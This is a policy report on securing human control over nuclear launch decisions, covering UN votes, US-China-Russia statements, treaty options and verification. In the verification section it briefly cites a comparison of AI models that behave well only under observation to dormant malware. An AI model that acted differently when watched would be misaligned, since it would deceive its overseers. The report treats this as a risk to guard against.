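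Several states that abstained on L.56 have described such objections. A sentence on better early warning would address the reasons that Japan and India gave. The preamble could also quote India's pledge next to those of the other nuclear-armed states and add the United States to the paragraph that credits France and the United Kingdom. India and the United States would then find it harder to say that the text ignores what they have already promised.

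The sponsors of resolution 80/23 might also reconsider their decision not to create any follow-up. Another 2025 resolution set up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and it passed by 170 votes to 2. France voted for it, so creating an expert body does not necessarily lose votes, even among nuclear-weapon states. Its sponsors, Brazil and Norway, scheduled the group's first meeting for 2027 to avoid any cost in the UN's 2026 budget. The United States objected to the expense anyway, and Russia announced that it would neither take part nor give the group's work any weight.

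Both governments would probably treat a group on human control the same way. An easier step would be to ask the Secretary-General to collect and publish states' written views on human control. Britain and Pakistan submitted their 2025 papers on military AI in response to such a request. A new request would invite the states that abstained to explain what they could accept before the next vote. Any nuclear-armed state could decline to answer, but the published report would show which ones had declined.

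The United States has asked the sponsors of recurring nuclear texts to submit them every two or three years, and Myanmar, which has submitted a disarmament resolution every year since 1995, told the committee it was considering a longer interval. A new draft on human control in 2027 would fit that schedule and still come before the 2028 NPT Preparatory Committee. Consultations would have to begin by July, as Mexico's did, and preferably earlier if the sponsors want to bring in a NATO member or a nuclear-armed state.

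## From separate pledges to a joint or binding commitment

A General Assembly majority can demand human control of nuclear weapons, but only the governments that own the weapons can put it into practice. They can commit to it in several ways, which differ in how many governments must agree and how hard it is to back out.

| Form | Who must agree | What it obliges | How a government gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
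| Separate national pledge | One government | Its own conduct, as it defines it | It words its next policy paper differently |
| Joint statement by two powers | Both | A political promise to each other | It stops repeating the statement |
| Joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states | All five | A political promise to one another | It stops repeating the statement, and four others can object |
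| NPT outcome document | In practice, every party at the conference | A political promise to all parties | It ignores the text and faces complaints at the next conference |
| Legally binding agreement | Each state that ratifies | A duty under international law | It gives formal notice, usually three or six months ahead |

Governments can weaken a national pledge without anyone noticing. Between 2022 and 2026, the United States dropped the reference to "all actions critical to" a launch from its pledge without announcing a change. Leaving a treaty is slower and more public. When the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it had to give six months' notice and state its reasons. A treaty therefore cannot stop a determined government from leaving, but the notice requirement gives other governments warning. Kimball, who wants the nuclear-armed states to act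 together or sign a binding agreement, calls changeable national policies "inadequate".

The agreement most likely to restrain autonomous nuclear systems would be a short, binding one between the United States, Russia and China that requires a human to authorise every launch and is open to the other nuclear-armed states. No government has publicly proposed a text. A written joint statement is a more realistic next step, but even that has proved difficult.

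### How the Biden-Xi statement came about

In the summer of 2024, China was still refusing to promise that only people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, who said all countries should "sign up" to keeping autonomous systems out of launch decisions. In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's declaration, which included that commitment.

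Two months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025), an opinion article in the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea*. Each government published its own summary of the meeting instead of signing a common text, and the summaries agreed on this point. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report, says that the first formal US-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. Diplomats therefore probably worked out the sentence in other meetings.

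Neither government has explained why China changed its mind, but the narrow wording probably helped. The commitment also fits China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which gives Beijing little reason to hurry a launch.

The two countries' delegations had met for talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China had since suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The Lima statement is thus good evidence that governments can agree on human control while making no progress on warheads. But Biden had only two months left in office, and no talks followed on how to carry out the principle.

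### US-Chinese talks in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 by seeking talks on the number of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February, and that month an American delegation met the Russians and the Chinese in Geneva. China said it was unreasonable to expect it to join arms-reduction talks when its arsenal was so much smaller (Asia Business Daily, *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China*, 2026). In April its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington was proposing (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

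Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published on the eve of the presidents' May summit in Beijing, recommended that they instead tell each other how they saw the risk that AI would lead to nuclear escalation, a subject on which they could make progress. The summit produced a plan for talks on AI, but the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

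At their next summit, in Washington in September, the presidents created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The new name could create a loophole in a nuclear text, because a government could argue that a promise about "super intelligence" does not cover an ordinary warning program, let alone an automatic trigger based on seismic sensors.

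Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Chinese, Russian and American officials discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a Bulgarian account of a *South China Morning Post* report, describes Moscow as wary of formal limits. The declaration Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November, which a Greek news site published in full as *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»*, does not mention AI. In it, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

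Trump and Xi apparently reached a separate understanding in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both Bessent's account and a vaguer one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which doesn't mention military operations. In Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control.

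Bessent's sentence is broader than the Lima one because it covers conventional operations, and launching them as well as deciding on them. But "involved" is a weak word, and nobody has said which operations count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. A delegation should therefore not quote Bessent's sentence as an agreed text. It can ask both governments to confirm the sentence in writing, and an ally of either could do so before the two presidents' next expected meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

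### The five-power statement of 2022

The five nuclear-weapon states have made a joint statement about nuclear war before. On 3 January 2022 their leaders declared that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Russian news agency TASS published the full text as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки"*. In it, each state also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons.

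That promise is the closest the five have come to a joint commitment about automation. A launch caused by a software fault would be unintended, but if a leader switches on an automatic system and it fires as designed, the government can say it intended the launch.

The statement was easier to agree on because its main sentence was old. Presidents Reagan and Gorbachev had used it at their Geneva summit in 1985, and Presidents Biden and Putin had repeated it in June 2021. The five also had a common reason to show some result, because they published the statement when an NPT Review Conference was due to open, although the pandemic had just forced a postponement. A commitment to human control could follow the same path. Two of the five have already published a sentence on it, which the others could adopt before the next Review Conference.

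The statement did little to restrain the governments that made it. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The other four governments could only quote the statement back to him. The sentence has nevertheless lasted, and Putin endorsed it again in Shenzhen.

Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 pledge with helping to create the conditions for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and for START I in 1991. This is plausible but hard to show, because Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy in many other ways at the time. The pledge also did not settle the dispute over American missile defence, and the leaders' talks in Reykjavik broke down over it in 1986. China and Russia object to American missile defence plans today.

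The five powers could add a sentence on human control to their joint text without a new forum, but China might ask for something in return. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, China usually responds to proposals on nuclear risk by saying the five should promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all reject that policy. Supporters of human control should keep the two proposals separate, because linking them would delay the easier one, human control, until the five agreed on no first use.

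### How the American declaration lost its nuclear clause

In 2023 the United States launched the voluntary *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. The original draft would have made the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States a standard for everyone, but the published version omits that promise. Kimball quotes the draft in a note to his July 2026 speech.

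Kimball doesn't explain the deletion. Most of the governments that endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the clause may have looked out of place in a text meant for them, but this is a guess. The clause was dropped without a vote or a public debate, and the 2022 promise itself did not change. The government that drafts a voluntary declaration can revise the text between versions. Governments that want to keep a nuclear clause should say, before the final version appears, that their endorsement depends on it.

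The deletion is also a reason to avoid putting a promise of human control over nuclear weapons in a general text on military AI. Drafters who want more signatures can remove the promise from a general text without damaging the rest, whereas removing it from a text devoted to it would leave nothing worth signing.

### Amending the NPT

The NPT could be made to include a binding rule on human control, since Article VIII sets out how to amend the treaty. The article requires so much agreement that nobody seriously proposes using it for this purpose:

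1. Any party can send a proposed amendment to the three governments that keep the treaty's records (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which circulate it.
2. If at least a third of the parties ask for a conference, the three governments must call one. With 191 parties, that takes 64 requests.
3. A majority of all parties must approve the amendment, which means 96 votes. These must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that was on the governing board of the IAEA when the amendment was circulated.
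4. The same combination of states must then ratify it. At that point it binds only those that have ratified, and others join when they choose to.

An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. About 130 states attended the 2026 Review Conference, and the required 96 votes would have been 74% of those present. The IAEA Board has 35 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states and usually India, which is not an NPT party. If all the others are parties, 34 governments can each block an amendment, either at the conference or later by not ratifying it. The remaining 62 votes could come from any other parties.

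If each of the 34 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 17% (0.95^34). The actual chance is much lower, because the American president would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate and Russia opposed even a non-binding sentence in 2026.

An amendment conference could also reopen the whole treaty to negotiation. Egypt might propose a clause on the Middle East, others might propose a deadline for disarmament, and some Western states would like stricter inspections. Few governments would risk the treaty for an amendment that, even if it succeeded, would in practice cover only the five nuclear-weapon states.

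Campaigners have sometimes used an amendment procedure to apply pressure. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests, has a similar rule, and in the late 1980s a group of states including Mexico and Indonesia collected enough requests to force a conference on banning all tests. It met in January 1991 and failed because the United States, which had a veto, opposed the ban. Negotiations on a full ban began in another forum three years later, after several governments had changed their policies for other reasons. The conference may have helped, but mainly by showing how many states wanted a ban. The General Assembly vote has already shown how many states support human control.

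A separate agreement would be much simpler. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a short agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which took effect at once and has no end date. Each agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as each deems necessary". France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow later in the decade. China has hardly any such agreements with Washington, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The 1971 text shows that these governments can accept a legal duty over their own command systems. But its wording leaves them almost as free as before, so a binding agreement with soft wording could restrain them less than a precise political promise.

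Kimball has suggested that a stricter agreement require advanced command systems to have automated "firebreaks" that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. It would also require the software that assists early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. Engineers can check whether two networks are connected more easily than diplomats can define human control, so the disconnection requirement would make a good treaty clause.

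### Going round a blocked forum

When consensus fails, supporters of a treaty can take it to a vote. They have done so three times in disarmament since the Cold War, with different results for the states that mattered most.

| Treaty | What blocked the consensus route | Vote | Main possessors or exporters outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | India, in the Conference on Disarmament | 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | The United States, China, Russia and six others have not ratified, so it is not in force |
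| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria, at a UN conference | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | The United States, Russia and India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | The nuclear-armed states, which would not negotiate a ban | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Nine of the 44 ratifications that the test-ban treaty needs are still missing. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that inaction by the nine states has put the norm against testing at risk. The treaty's monitoring network is in place, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

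The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to refuse arms exports if they know the weapons would be used for atrocities. It needed only 50 ratifications and entered into force within two years. The United States signed, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed. The two countries account for about half of the world's exports of major arms, so much of the trade falls outside the treaty. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom joined, and China, which had abstained in 2013, joined in 2020. A major power can therefore join a treaty adopted by majority vote later, especially if its diplomats helped to write the text before consensus failed.

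The nuclear ban treaty was even quicker. With a mandate from the General Assembly, its supporters finished the text in about four weeks of talks and adopted it on 7 July 2017. Because the nuclear-armed states stayed away, the supporters could write a complete ban, but no government that joined has had to dismantle a weapon. Members did take on some real duties, such as refusing to host other countries' nuclear weapons and helping victims of past tests.

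A majority treaty on human control would probably end up like the ban treaty. The General Assembly could adopt it with 118 votes, and 50 states could bring it into force, but no launch system would change. If it had a ratification rule like the test ban's, Russia or Israel could keep it from entering into force. Supporters would also lose their best argument, that the five powers already accept the principle. Governments that refused to sign would have to explain why, and they might do so by attacking the principle itself.

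Non-nuclear states could still make a useful promise to each other. Several American allies host radars or satellite ground stations that contribute to nuclear warning, and they could agree not to supply data to any system that launches without human authorisation. This would cover only a small part of the problem, and an ally would find it hard to know where its data went, but the governments making the promise would at least have data to withhold.

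### What could persuade the nuclear-armed states

The clearest interest these states share is avoiding accidents, because a mistaken launch by one endangers them all. Su and colleagues find that nuclear-armed and other states have similar worries about unreliable AI and corrupted training data. But a government that fears missing a stealthy attack may want faster warning and more automation. According to Su and colleagues, a state that fears being left behind may also automate further or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack.

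It also helps that Britain, France and the United States would not have to change anything to sign a promise that people will authorise each launch. Signing would still make a later change of policy more embarrassing. The Trump administration is wary even of promises that require little change. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent hopes to exchange practices with China for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", but also that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten the American lead.

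Reciprocity matters when a government would like to automate but would rather that nobody did. Suppose two rivals each consider an automatic retaliation system. The system gives its owner a benefit, b, by making the threat to retaliate more certain. It also has a yearly chance, p, of firing by mistake, which would cause each side a loss, L, because the victim would fire back. A state that thinks only of itself automates when b is greater than pL. If both automate, each faces the risk from two systems and is left with b − 2pL, so both are worse off than if neither had automated when b is less than 2pL.

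With b at 150 and pL at 100, each state gains 50 by automating, whatever the other does. But if both automate, each ends up at 150 − 200 = −50, whereas both would be at zero if neither did. An agreement not to automate therefore makes both better off whenever b lies between pL and 2pL. Below that range, neither state wants the system, so each gives up nothing by promising not to build it. Above it, both prefer automation despite the risk. The numbers are invented, and governments cannot measure any of these quantities. The calculation also leaves out whether a more certain threat calms or alarms the rival.

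Su and colleagues also found a practical obstacle to a reciprocal promise. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software for technical command systems. The American term also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces. The two governments could sign the same sentence about these systems and each believe the other had promised more than it had. A rule about authorising a launch would avoid this problem.

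### Would a state with an automatic system lose more than its rivals?

A government that doubts its forces would survive a first strike can object that a ban on automatic launch would harm it more than rivals whose forces are better protected.

The calculation above partly supports this objection. If the benefit of automation is 150 for the vulnerable state and only 20 for its rival, with pL still at 100, only the vulnerable state automates. It nets 150 − 100 = 50, while its rival, which bears the risk without any benefit, ends up at −100. A ban moves both to zero, so the vulnerable state loses 50 and the rival gains 100. The vulnerable state is right to expect compensation, and its rival could pay the full 50 and still gain 50.

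In return, the rival could limit the weapons that make the other state feel vulnerable, such as missiles that could reach its capital in a few minutes. This would also give that state less reason to want automation. Russia and China would probably also ask about Golden Dome, the missile defence project that President Trump announced in 2025. A ban on automatic launch would not restrict it, although it is meant to stop the missiles that would survive a first strike.

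The objection is weaker when applied to Russia, which says that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. If that is true, Perimeter already needs a person to authorise a launch, and Russia would give up no existing capability under the rule. If it is false, Russia cannot publicly ask for compensation without admitting so. Russian diplomats could still say that they want to keep the option of launching without human authorisation in the future, but that is a weaker basis for seeking concessions.

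A state can also keep most of its power to retaliate by giving officers in protected command posts advance authority to launch. It would lose only the certainty that nobody will hesitate. No compensation could preserve that certainty, because the rule is meant to remove it.

China's nuclear posture is changing, which is a reason to agree on the rule soon. The Arms Control Association's June 2026 report summarises findings by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China has begun to keep some silo-based missiles at higher readiness and may be moving towards launching a counterstrike on early warning of an attack. A force that has only minutes to fire gains more from automation than one that plans to absorb an attack first. China could accept the rule more easily now than after it has built such a system.

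### Linking human control to arms talks

The expiry of New START left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Both governments have reasons to negotiate a replacement, which could include a promise about human control. Negotiating limits on missiles and launch procedures together would allow for the compensation that a vulnerable state might want.

The governments disagree about who should take part in those talks. The United States wants China to join, but China says that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first. Russia has called for Britain and France to be included, and they are as reluctant as China. After the 2026 Review Conference, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking". A proposal tied to these talks could wait for years. The United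 States and China agreed on the Biden-Xi statement while their arms talks were suspended, which suggests that a separate track is faster.

A promise on human control would fit better with smaller measures to prevent misunderstandings. The European Council on Foreign Relations recommends that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches and that China set up a risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow. China has refused to commit to further notification agreements, yet it voluntarily warned other countries before its submarine missile tests in 2024 and 2026. It may similarly prefer to state a rule on human control in parallel with the others instead of signing a common one. Parallel statements would be easier to undo, but matching ones published on the same day would still be better than today's differing ones.

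The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no public agenda yet, so human control could be its first item. *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, on the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo, quotes a source who said China, Russia and the United States could reach agreement on the role of AI in nuclear command. According to the source, China sees progress on nuclear matters as a way to steady its relations with Washington. Officials have therefore probably exchanged some wording already, though their leaders did not use it.

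Britain and France could join through the "P5 process", the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says this dialogue has stalled but calls it a crucial route to modest steps on new technologies and crisis communication. Kimball warns against letting five-party talks delay bilateral ones, since five governments with very different forces may agree on little.

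Delegations from non-nuclear states will not take part in either set of talks. They can still write to the five nuclear-weapon states before the 2028 NPT Preparatory Committee, asking them to issue a one-sentence joint statement on human control by then and suggesting the wording. If the five issue it, the parties can quote it in an outcome document in 2031, which would put the promise on record with every NPT party. The five could then turn the same sentence into a short agreement with a notice period for withdrawal. If the five refuse to issue the statement, the other parties can ask each of them which words it could not accept.

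## Checking that a commitment is kept

If the five nuclear-weapon states promised that a person would authorise every launch, other governments would have few ways to check whether they kept their word. Saltini writes that there is "no simple way to verify" that humans have the final say over nuclear decisions. Governments can question each other's accounts and watch some activities from outside, but neither lets them observe the decision itself.

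### Why warheads are easier to check

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count or measure. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

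Human control depends on software and procedures, which governments keep secret and can change quickly. A missile silo takes months to dig, so a satellite that passes once a week will photograph the work many times, but an engineer can install a launch program overnight and remove it just as fast when inspectors announce a visit.

Access to the computers would be of limited help. Inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters a single character. By recalculating it on their next visit, they could learn whether the program had changed without reading it. But they couldn't tell from a matching fingerprint what the program does or whether there is a second computer in the next room. Routine security updates would also change the fingerprint, so inspectors would find a harmless mismatch on most visits.

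Machine-learning software is also hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz say that the tools for interpreting such models cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Procedures are no easier to inspect. A manual may require two officers to confirm an alarm, but outsiders can't tell whether the officers would do so if missiles appeared to be on the way.

Inspectors would also need an agreed standard, which the competing major powers still lack, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda, who has drawn lessons from nuclear verification for limits on AI, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026).

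### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know much more about weapons than about who would fire them. In China's case, Liang (2026) reports the Pentagon's finding that the country has put missiles in about 100 silos at its new bases, and that it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. The Pentagon concluded that China can fire many silo-based missiles rapidly. China's white paper of November 2025 said of the command system only that the country was improving "strategic early warning, command and control" and several other capabilities. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer would start such a launch.

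Uncrewed carriers are easier to monitor. Russia needs ships, a test range and a special submarine for Poseidon, and journalists have reported on the submarine's sea trials. Foreign navies may be able to estimate the vehicle's speed and range from a test. They could see it change course but not tell whether a person ordered the turn or the vehicle made it autonomously. Other governments could therefore verify a ban on testing or deploying such carriers much more easily than a ban on letting them choose their own targets.

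Some evidence of a broken pledge may be deliberately false, because a government could gain by claiming to have an automated nuclear system that it never built. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz presented more than 100 British members of parliament with a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike. The members were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence when an automated system controlled the threat, according to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a Bulgarian summary of their article. A boast about automatic retaliation is therefore weak evidence of a breach, though other governments would be right to ask about it.

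### The transparency paradox

Any detail that makes a promise believable may also help an enemy. If a government revealed that it always waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning, an attacker would know to jam the radar. If it revealed which program analyses its satellite data, hackers would know what to corrupt. José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender named this problem in the title of his December 2025 *Arms Control Today* article, *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control*.

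Secrecy also carries risks, because a rival that knows nothing about a command system has to guess, and military planners tend to assume the worst. If they wrongly believe that the other side has automated its retaliation, they may automate theirs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, accepts that openness is uncomfortable in such a secretive field, but argues that public definitions and doctrines on AI could reduce tension.

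The paradox is strongest for technical details and much weaker for rules. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the rule that a person must authorise each launch, but a great deal from a wiring diagram. A government can also tell rival experts more in a closed meeting than it puts in a public report. Kimball proposes keeping AI tools physically disconnected from launch authority, and cites Friedlaender's article for further discussion. This separation may ease the paradox, because a state could describe it without explaining how either side of it works.

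### What each measure could reveal

Publishing doctrine is the least demanding measure, and the General Assembly has already asked the nuclear-weapon states to do it in resolution 80/23. A published doctrine shows only what a government is willing to say, but others can compare each version with the next, as with the American pledges of 2022 and 2026.

National reports to the NPT put such statements on a regular schedule. The 2010 action plan encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form, and in 2014 they submitted reports under common headings, to which a section on human control could be added. But governments write these reports about themselves, and other parties have had little chance to question them. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the failed 2026 outcome document provided for "structured, in-person discussions" of the nuclear-weapon states' reports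 at the next Review Conference. A delegation could ask for a trial session at the 2028 Preparatory Committee instead of waiting until 2031. Questioning officials in person would show whether they can explain their answers or only repeat them.

The standing group of government experts that Kimball proposes could go further, because the same people would compare answers over several years. Su and colleagues suggest a useful first task, which is for nuclear-armed states to identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. The group would not carry out inspections. Experts at a Washington meeting in February 2026 doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

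Panda proposes an expert exchange on verification and advises doing the technical work even when agreement looks unlikely. The test ban supports this advice. Government scientists began working on a worldwide seismic network in 1976, twenty years before the treaty was ready, so diplomats could build on a system the scientists had already tried out.

States could also exchange information on testing and failure. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems that would include deliberate attacks on the software and checks on how well people and machines work together. Rivals are unlikely to share results, but they could share methods, such as planting a false alarm in an exercise to see whether officers catch it. A good laboratory result is still only partial evidence of how a system would behave in a crisis. Help Net Security's *Proving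 what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares AI models that behave well only under observation to malicious software that stays inactive until it leaves the test environment.

The 1971 American-Soviet agreement on accidental war already provides a legal basis for reporting some failures. It requires each side to notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments could agree that the notification requirement covers a serious false alarm by AI software without writing a new treaty.

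Crisis hotlines let states check something different, whether an alarm is real. During the 2026 Review Conference, 50 countries supported a Swiss statement that listed crisis communication among the measures that had helped prevent nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) asks the five nuclear-weapon states to disclose the status of their hotlines and set dates for repairing any gaps. This is a modest request. Hotlines help only if the message reaches the right people in time. Norway told Russia about its 1995 research rocket in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

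### Keeping AI tools away from launch authority

Under the physical separation Kimball proposes, no cable or radio link connects the computers that run AI to the equipment that sends or carries out a launch order, so a person has to read the output on one side and act on the other.

States could also bar AI systems from obtaining or generating launch codes. A system without the codes cannot issue a valid order, even if someone connects it by mistake. A government could tell others that it follows this rule without revealing how its codes work.

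Outsiders would still find separation difficult to check. Inspectors who traced every cable in a command post would learn far too much about it. A state might instead let them examine a replica, or have its own auditors certify the real site. The state could cheat under either method, and it could restore a connection a week after the visit.

American plans would also connect nuclear and conventional networks more closely, which would weaken any promise to keep them separate. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for linking the command systems of all its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications. AI is central to the part of that strategy that interprets incoming information. Kimball warns that a fault or cyberattack in the conventional part of a shared network could then affect the nuclear part.

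Separation also does not stop software from misleading people. If software wrongly reports an attack, an officer can still carry that report across the room, as a cable would have. Separation protects well against a launch without a person, but hardly at all against a launch by a person whom the software has misled.

### A one-page reporting form

A delegation could attach a short form to a working paper in 2028 and ask each nuclear-weapon state to complete it. The example below has eight questions about rules and responsibilities, and a government can answer each in a sentence or two. The answers shown come from American documents and testimony that Kimball quotes, the 2022 paper by the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and published accounts of the American warning system.

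| Question | What the United States has made public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can order nuclear use, and can a machine ever give or transfer that authority? | Only the president can order it, and a human stays "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate or terminate" use | Whether software could transfer authority if the leadership were dead or cut off |
| 2. Must a person act to launch each weapon after the event that prompts the launch? | By law, AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Whether that action could come before the event, as a standing instruction |
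| 3. Can any nuclear weapon choose or change its own target after release? | The Pentagon's older definition of "in the loop" implies that a person selects the target | A plain yes or no |
| 4. At which stages between warning and launch do you use AI? | Strategic Command uses it to analyse "vast data streams" | Whether it judges warnings or proposes strikes |
| 5. Must two independent systems confirm an attack before leaders act? | Officers look for radar confirmation of satellite warnings | Whether a rule requires this, and whether one program interprets both sources |
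| 6. What have you done to give leaders more time? | Policies exist to allow "sufficient time" in a crisis | A concrete example |
| 7. Who tests AI for nuclear command, and can they stop its use? | Pentagon rules require testing of autonomous weapons | Whether the rules cover warning software, and who has a veto |
| 8. How many serious false warnings have you had since your last report? | A Senate report counted 147 in 18 months of 1979 and 1980 | Any recent figure |

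The United States comes closest to a full answer on the first two questions, which concern the order and the launch. Its answers are less complete on the stages that inform the president. The Senate published its count for the last question in the middle of the Cold War without any obvious harm, though that question may look like the most sensitive. The count also showed how often officers had to dismiss an alarm.

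Britain could give the best answer to question 6, because its submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire. On question 2, it might reply that a prime minister wrote the sealed letters and a submarine commander would still have to decide to act on them. That would be reasonable and would make its pledge clearer.

Russia's form would have the most blanks. On question 1, its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, and its 2026 national report says human judgement plays a decisive role. On question 5, the doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch but does not specify what makes the data reliable. Russia has published nothing that would answer question 2 for Perimeter or question 3 for Poseidon.

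A government could lie on the form, but its false statement would be on record, and a defector, a leaked document or a later government might expose it. A blank answer isn't proof of wrongdoing, since a state may refuse on principle to discuss its forces. But if a state answers seven questions and skips the one about machines transferring launch authority, other parties know to ask about it.

Domestic bodies can check some answers that foreigners cannot. Members of the US Congress with security clearance can question Strategic Command about its software in closed hearings, and Congress has already written human control into law. Parliamentary committees in Britain and France have narrower access. Neither China nor Russia has an independent legislature that could do this, so under a system that relied on domestic oversight, some of the five nuclear-weapon states would face much closer scrutiny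 than others.

### Signs that a pledge is empty

A government can technically keep its promise to have a human in the loop even if that person contributes nothing to the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers this a greater danger than direct machine control. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he warned that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions.

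The easiest sign to check is how much time a leader has to decide. The leader needs enough time to ask a question and get an answer from someone who did not rely on the same software. If the procedure leaves only enough time to say yes or no, approval is a formality. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting noted that slow human channels can calm a crisis, which is a reason not to treat every saved minute as an improvement.

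Exercises can show whether people use the time they have. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack in 20 exercises. If officers reject 16 of those reports, the human step removes 80% of the errors. If they reject only one, it removes 5%, and the officers are mostly confirming the software's reports. A government could publish this percentage without revealing anything about its sensors. The percentage could mislead, though, because officers who expect a planted error will look harder for it than they would on ordinary duty.

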